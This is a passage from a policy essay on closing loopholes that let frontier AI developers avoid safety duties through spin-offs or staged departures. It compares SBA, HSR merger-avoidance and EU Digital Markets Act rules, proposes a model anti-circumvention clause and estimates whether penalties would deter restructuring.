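Many real cases would fall between these two. Larkfield might supply $300 million of Marlow's $700 million in return for non-voting shares, require Marlow to spend $250 million of it on Larkfield's computers, and ask for advance notice of new models. Read literally, the SBA rule would make the firms affiliates, because Larkfield is giving money to a firm that its former leaders run. The CMA would look more at whether Marlow could manage without Larkfield. Larkfield's influence might be small if Marlow had a second cloud supplier and enough money to finish its model, but Marlow would be much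 harder to call independent if Larkfield could end the project by withdrawing.

### False positives and misses

The SBA rule would wrongly include some independent firms because it covers help given "for a fee or otherwise". For example, five researchers might leave a company that also runs a large cloud business, raise their own money, and rent the company's computers at the advertised price, as thousands of other customers do. If one of them was a key employee, their start-up could become an affiliate of their old employer merely because it chose that supplier. Three of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models, so this would happen often.

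A legislature could exempt services that the old employer sells to unconnected customers on similar terms. The exemption would not cover free or heavily discounted computers, a cluster built for one firm, or a contract that stopped the start-up from using other suppliers. FTC staff found that some cloud partners gave AI developers discounts well above those advertised. But other large customers may get private discounts too, so a regulator would have to compare the start-up's price with what those customers pay.

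If regulators wrongly decide that an old employer controls an independent start-up, the framework and audit they require can still reduce the risk from the start-up's model. The main drawback is the expense for a start-up without a rich backer. It therefore makes sense to measure how much help the old employer gives, because a firm with free computers and $300 million in ready-made contracts can usually afford an auditor.

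Wrongly finding control could also discourage useful support. Larkfield might refuse to invest in Marlow, its former researchers' company, if that gave it new duties. Regulators could reduce this problem by counting Larkfield's revenue towards Marlow's size without placing duties on Larkfield, though Marlow might still turn down the investment to avoid an audit.

Missed cases of control are harder to discover. The SBA gets help from losing bidders, who can protest if they think a competitor is only pretending to be small. The case SmallGovCon describes began with a protest from a company called Serrato. AI developers don't bid against each other for exemptions, so a rival may not know or care that Marlow has no framework. An AI regulator would have to rely more on required disclosure of contracts and on reports from employees.

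The regulator would also have to act faster than the CMA, whose OpenAI investigation lasted almost 15 months, because Marlow would need only seven months to train and release its first model. If the regulator already had evidence that all four SBA conditions were true, the law could require the framework while Marlow tried to prove its independence, much like the cash deposit on imports. Unlike a deposit, the money Marlow spent on compliance would not be refunded if it succeeded.

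## Fixed definitions or a general ban on circumvention?

A company that knows the exact legal threshold can stay just below it. Larkfield could hold 24% of a venture instead of 25%, or pay Labs $48 million in licence fees instead of $51 million. Legislators can respond by adding more thresholds. They can also add an anti-circumvention clause, which lets officials disregard a transaction or structure that a company uses to avoid a legal duty.

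### What each kind of rule does well

With a fixed numerical threshold, a founder can check the company's accounts and quickly know whether the law applies. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that without that certainty, some firms will do more than the law requires and others will break it by mistake. The public will pay for the extra lawsuits. Fixed definitions are also cheap to apply and hard to abuse, because officials who can't choose which companies the law covers can't use it to punish critics or spare friends.

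The case for a broad clause is that nobody can list in advance every structure a company might use to escape its obligations. Without such a clause, according to *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge* (Franck and Peitz, 2023), a company banned from one profitable practice looks for another with the same result, legislators spend years banning that too, and the company moves on to a third.

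*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that frontier AI regulation start mostly with broad principles and become more specific as regulators learn. Its argument is about safety practices, however, and is weaker for deciding whom a law covers. A developer can work out with officials over several months what adequate testing means, but it needs to know whether it must test at all before it starts training.

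### The American merger rule

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the federal government of a large merger and wait before they close the deal. A regulation from 1978, 16 CFR 801.90, covers any transaction or device "entered into or employed for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to file. Under it, officials disregard the device and apply the act to "the substance of the transaction".

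In an example from the FTC's *§ 801.90* (2010), one company owns twenty separately incorporated hardware stores and wants to sell them all to the same buyer. The parties sign five contracts for $12 million each and complete them on five successive days. Each contract is below the $50 million filing threshold (before adjustments), but together they are worth $60 million. If the parties split the sale to avoid filing, the rule treats the contracts as one sale.

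An early case involved a newly formed firm with no financial history, much like Labs. In 1987 Beazer, a British construction company, wanted to buy the American company Koppers. It bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares, just under the $15 million filing threshold at the time. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions, and the partnership bought more shares. The partnership had no balance sheet yet and no partner held half of it, so it was too small to have to file, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). The government called the partnership an avoidance device, and Beazer paid $760,000 to settle.

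The most recent case shows how officials prove purpose. In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart devices, bought JC Medical from Genesis MedTech for $115 million plus later payments with a stated value of about $1.8 million. That total was below the $119.5 million threshold. Edwards also agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis. The day after buying JC Medical, Edwards agreed to buy the only other company running American trials of the same kind of heart valve.

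According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Edwards wanted a price below the threshold because it feared a long review, but Genesis valued JC Medical at $125 million to $150 million and refused to go that low, so JC Medical proposed the investment to close the gap. The parties sent the terms of both deals in a single email, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC and DOJ Secure $12 Million Settlement for HSR Act Violations* (2026). When the head of the other valve company asked whether the purchase had needed a review, an Edwards executive replied "Nope below the threshold! Intentional", as PYMNTS reports.

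In July 2026 Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, which the FTC called the largest penalty ever for failing to file. Both companies deny breaking the law. *Analyzing Whether an HSR Filing Is Necessary* (Leckerman, Wyant and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 a day. If the violation lasted the 721 days from the purchase until the government sued, the maximum was about $38 million for each company, roughly four times what Edwards agreed to pay. The Justice Department says it reduced the penalties partly because the companies were willing to settle.

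The case is good evidence that a general clause can work against a structure its drafters never described. But it also suggests that violations may be hard to detect. According to Squire Patton Boggs, this one came to light only because the FTC was investigating the second purchase. If Edwards had stopped at one company, officials might never have seen the emails.

### When the company has another reason

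Most restructurings have several purposes, and lawyers disagree about how much the purposes other than avoiding the obligation matter. FTC staff use a "but for" test, in which they consider whether the parties would have chosen the same form of deal if they didn't have to file and wait.

A legitimate motive doesn't necessarily excuse avoidance. In 2016 Toshiba needed money from the sale of its medical business before its financial year ended on 31 March, too soon for a merger review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and a single non-voting share, while a specially created company bought the voting shares for $900. FTC staff later accepted that Toshiba's wish to avoid bankruptcy may have been legitimate. But they considered the structure an avoidance device because Toshiba got its money in time only by delaying the merger filing. They said a tax saving unrelated to the filing would have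 been different. Canon and Toshiba each paid a $2.5 million penalty.

HSF Kramer, a law firm that advises companies on such deals, reads the rule more narrowly. It thinks parties may price a deal just under the threshold, even specifically to avoid filing, as long as that really is the whole price. It would look for signs of pretence, such as a middleman who bears no risk or shares that change hands again after the review.

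The firm applies this to the chipmaker Nvidia, which in December 2025 paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to technology from the chip company Groq and hired Groq's chief executive and core engineers. Two senators suggested that the companies had chosen this form to avoid review. HSF Kramer replies that the FTC has never treated a non-exclusive licence or the hiring of staff as reportable. Looking past a deal's form to its substance doesn't help if the law doesn't cover the substance either.

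Larkfield's spin-off of Labs would be a hard case under a clause like this, because the new company would be genuine, with thousands of shareholders. If Larkfield split for tax reasons and the loss of its safety duties was incidental, even the FTC's stricter test would probably allow it. A clause based only on purpose would therefore miss companies that escape their duties by accident, even though the public is no safer when the escape is accidental.

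Purpose may also become harder to prove as companies learn from cases like Edwards. Leckerman and colleagues advise clients to record the legitimate business reasons for any deal structure. This is sensible advice for honest companies, but such records would be just as useful to companies that restructure to escape their obligations.

### Europe's ban on splitting services

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts special duties on the largest online platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers". The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets several thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU for a service such as a search engine or an app store.

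Under Article 13(1), a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services "in order to circumvent the quantitative thresholds". If a company splits a messaging service with 60 million users into two apps with 30 million each to stay under the 45 million threshold, the European Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper. The Commission needs only a suspicion of circumvention to demand information.

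The words "in order to" make this part of Article 13 depend on purpose, like the American rule. Article 13(4) depends on effect, because it forbids a gatekeeper from doing anything that "undermines effective compliance" with its duties, by contract, technology or any other means, and does not mention intent.

Franck and Peitz propose three steps for applying the effects test. Officials first identify the result a duty was meant to achieve or prevent. They then examine the suspicious practice's effect in the market, and finally decide whether the two are equivalent. These steps are simple to apply to Labs. The framework duty is meant to make businesses that build powerful models publish a plan for disasters. After the spin-off, the same team builds such models without a public plan, which is the situation the duty was meant to prevent.

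Franck and Peitz acknowledge that the method has limits. They think Article 13 does not empower officials and courts to treat the redesign of a company's whole business as circumvention, even if its effects resemble those of a forbidden practice. Likewise, a developer that really gives up frontier training should be free of the duties that go with it.

Two other parts of the European law make circumvention less rewarding. The Commission can designate a company below the thresholds if it has the same kind of market power, whatever the company intended, though it allows itself about 12 months to investigate. A gatekeeper also keeps its duties while the Commission reviews its status, whereas under American state law a developer drops out of the large tier automatically when its revenue falls below the threshold.

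The European Commission says it continuously checks for attempts to circumvent the act. The act is much younger than the American merger rule, so the American cases are the better guide to how such a clause works in practice.

### A model clause for AI duties

An AI law could use fixed facts to decide most cases and keep a general clause for the rest. A short version might read:

1. A firm has the duties of a large frontier developer for 36 months after it starts a frontier training run or first offers a frontier model to others, if in the previous 24 months it obtained any of these from a large frontier developer or its affiliates: the weights of a frontier model; five or more people who had major roles in the developer's frontier AI work; or at least half the computing power for the run.
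2. The firm can end these duties early by showing that the people left by their own choice, and that it could continue without weights, money, computers or customers from the developer. Services that the developer sells to unconnected customers on similar terms do not count against it.
3. A firm may ask the regulator for a ruling before it starts. The regulator must answer within 30 days, and until it does answer, a firm that has waited that long has only the lighter duties. A ruling binds the regulator as long as the firm's statements were true and remain true.
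4. If any other arrangement lets a large developer's frontier AI work continue without its duties, the regulator shall apply the act to the substance of the arrangement. The duties begin when the regulator notifies the firm. Penalties for the time before that require proof that the firm meant to avoid or delay a duty.

Paragraph 1 is a presumption, so the firm has to disprove the connection. This is fair, since the firm has the contracts and knows why its people left. The staff test is much easier to meet than the one for successor firms, which requires most of a unit's staff and its training code. That is tolerable because a firm with a good explanation can rebut the presumption within weeks.

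The 24-month period is a compromise. Developers could easily wait out a shorter period, while a longer one would cover people whose knowledge of their old employer's methods was out of date. Few developers would go two years without a frontier model just to avoid an audit, because that is a long time in this industry.

Under paragraph 4, a firm must publish a framework from then on if its actions have the effect of circumvention, but it can be fined for past conduct only if circumvention was their purpose.

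### One innocent departure and one staged one

In the first version of the example, Marlow gets nothing from Larkfield. The presumption still applies, because more than five of Marlow's founders had major roles in Larkfield's frontier work. In June 2027, three months before its first frontier run, Marlow asks the regulator for a ruling and submits its list of investors, its cloud contract and a sworn statement that Larkfield gives it nothing. The regulator confirms in July that Marlow is independent, and from then on only Marlow's own size matters. If the application costs $50,000 in legal fees, that is less than 0.01% of the $700 million Marlow raised.

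In the staged version, Larkfield licenses its weights to Marlow and supplies Marlow with customers and most of its computing. All three parts of the presumption apply, and Marlow can't show that it could operate without Larkfield. So Marlow needs a framework from the start of its run in September, and officials don't have to establish anyone's intent at Larkfield.

Larkfield's lawyers could, however, design the deal so that it doesn't meet paragraph 1. Larkfield might send four researchers now and the others 25 months later, supply 49% of the computing power, and let Marlow train on the model's outputs instead of handing over the weights. The regulator would then have to use paragraph 4 and argue that Larkfield's work was continuing at Marlow, and a court might disagree. But Larkfield would have accepted a slower and more awkward arrangement, and an email explaining why it chose 49% would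 be valuable evidence.

Labs could not use the exception in paragraph 2, even with thousands of shareholders, because its researchers moved under Larkfield's plan and not by their own choice.

### Would the penalties deter anyone?

A company that cares only about money will restructure if the gain is larger than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Under the present state laws, the penalty may be zero, because Labs doesn't break any rule by being small. With an anti-circumvention clause, Labs would violate the law by not having a framework, so the size of the fine would affect the decision to restructure.

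Suppose Labs avoids the heavier duties for 18 months. The $10 million annual cost assumed earlier consists of $4 million for a framework and its filings and $6 million for an audit. California doesn't require an audit, so Labs would save only the cost of the framework and filings, or $6 million over the 18 months. Under the federal bill, it would save the full $15 million. If skipping the safety work also lets Labs release its model a month earlier, and it keeps a third of that month's $150 million in sales, it gains another $50 million.

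California's penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Failing to publish a framework counts as one violation, judging by the examples in Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Labs would also miss six quarterly summaries of its internal risks. If each missed summary counts as a separate violation, Labs could owe at most $7 million.

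Eighteen months is about 550 days, and the federal bill allows 90 days to publish a framework, which leaves about 460 days of possible violation. At $1 million a day, a missing framework alone could cost Labs $460 million. The table shows how likely a penalty would have to be for Labs to gain nothing by restructuring. The last column assumes that Labs pays a quarter of the maximum, as Edwards did.

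| What Labs gains | Gain | Break-even chance at the maximum penalty | Break-even chance at a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: no framework | $6 million | 86% | Penalty always too small |
| California: no framework, release a month earlier | $56 million | Penalty always too small | Penalty always too small |
| Federal bill: no framework or audit | $15 million | 3% | 13% |
| Federal bill: no framework or audit, release a month earlier | $65 million | 14% | 57% |

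Only the penalty caps come from the legal texts. The costs and the head start are guesses, and the results depend heavily on them. Still, California's fines would do little to deter a company that gained even a few days on its competitors. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Under the earlier maximum, seven violations would have cost up to $70 million, and a 9% chance of paying that would have cancelled out the $6 million saving.

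The model clause would raise the expected penalty without raising the fine. Suppose officials have an 80% chance of noticing a staged departure and, if they must prove its purpose, a 50% chance of winning. The overall chance of a penalty is then 40%. With a federal penalty of $115 million (a quarter of the maximum), the expected cost is $46 million, which is more than the $15 million saving but less than the $65 million gain from also releasing early. If the presumption raises the chance of winning to 90%, the overall chance rises to 72% and the expected cost to about $83 million, which is more than either gain. In California, a 72% chance of paying the full $7 million penalty makes the expected cost only about $5 million.

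The federal bill's heaviest penalty would deter firms from defying an emergency order, rather than from restructuring to escape their obligations. A firm that kept training a model throughout a 45-day order could owe $10 million a day, or $450 million in total. The penalty would apply only after the government had found an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Vagueness, discretion and too few staff

The merger rule shows that the vagueness objection has some force. FTC staff have for years declined to tell companies whether 801.90 applies to a particular deal, saying that it depends too much on the facts. They also withdrew 2003 advice that a special dividend could never be an avoidance device, so companies could no longer rely on it in their planning.

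Binding rulings would fix most of this for AI, where the regulator would receive few requests. Limiting fines to deliberate avoidance would also help, because a firm that misread paragraph 4 in good faith would have to start complying but wouldn't be fined for its earlier non-compliance. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, and say that a more rule-based approach might be better if they can't. Larkfield, with $2 billion in revenue, can cope with it. Marlow might not be able to, so the clause gives newcomers numbers and a deadline, and applies its open-ended part only to arrangements that continue a large developer's work.

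Official discretion is harder to deal with. A regulator could open a paragraph 4 case against a company whose owner had annoyed the government, and the investigation would harm the company even if it won. The regulator could also ignore an obvious evasion by a company friendly to the government. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a single official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would be responsible for much of the rulemaking.

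Besides that official, state attorneys general who opt in could seek the bill's penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so a favoured developer would need allies in more than one government to avoid them. This also gives more politicians a chance to pursue a company they dislike. Published reasons and a quick appeal to a court would limit the damage, as would the modest remedy, because a firm that wrongly lost its case would have to write a framework and hire an auditor but could continue training models.

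Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise, and urge governments to build it up quickly. Rulings under the model clause would need little of that expertise, because staff would mostly read contracts and employment records, which lawyers and accountants can do. If five new firms a year asked for a ruling and each request took two people a month, the work would total ten person-months a year.

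Enforcing paragraph 4 would require people who understand how developers train models and can tell whether one firm's work is really continuing inside another. HSF Kramer describes enforcement of the merger rule as sporadic, even though the agencies that enforce it have specialist lawyers and decades of practice. A state with a small AI office could enact the first three paragraphs now and add the fourth once it had hired people to enforce it.
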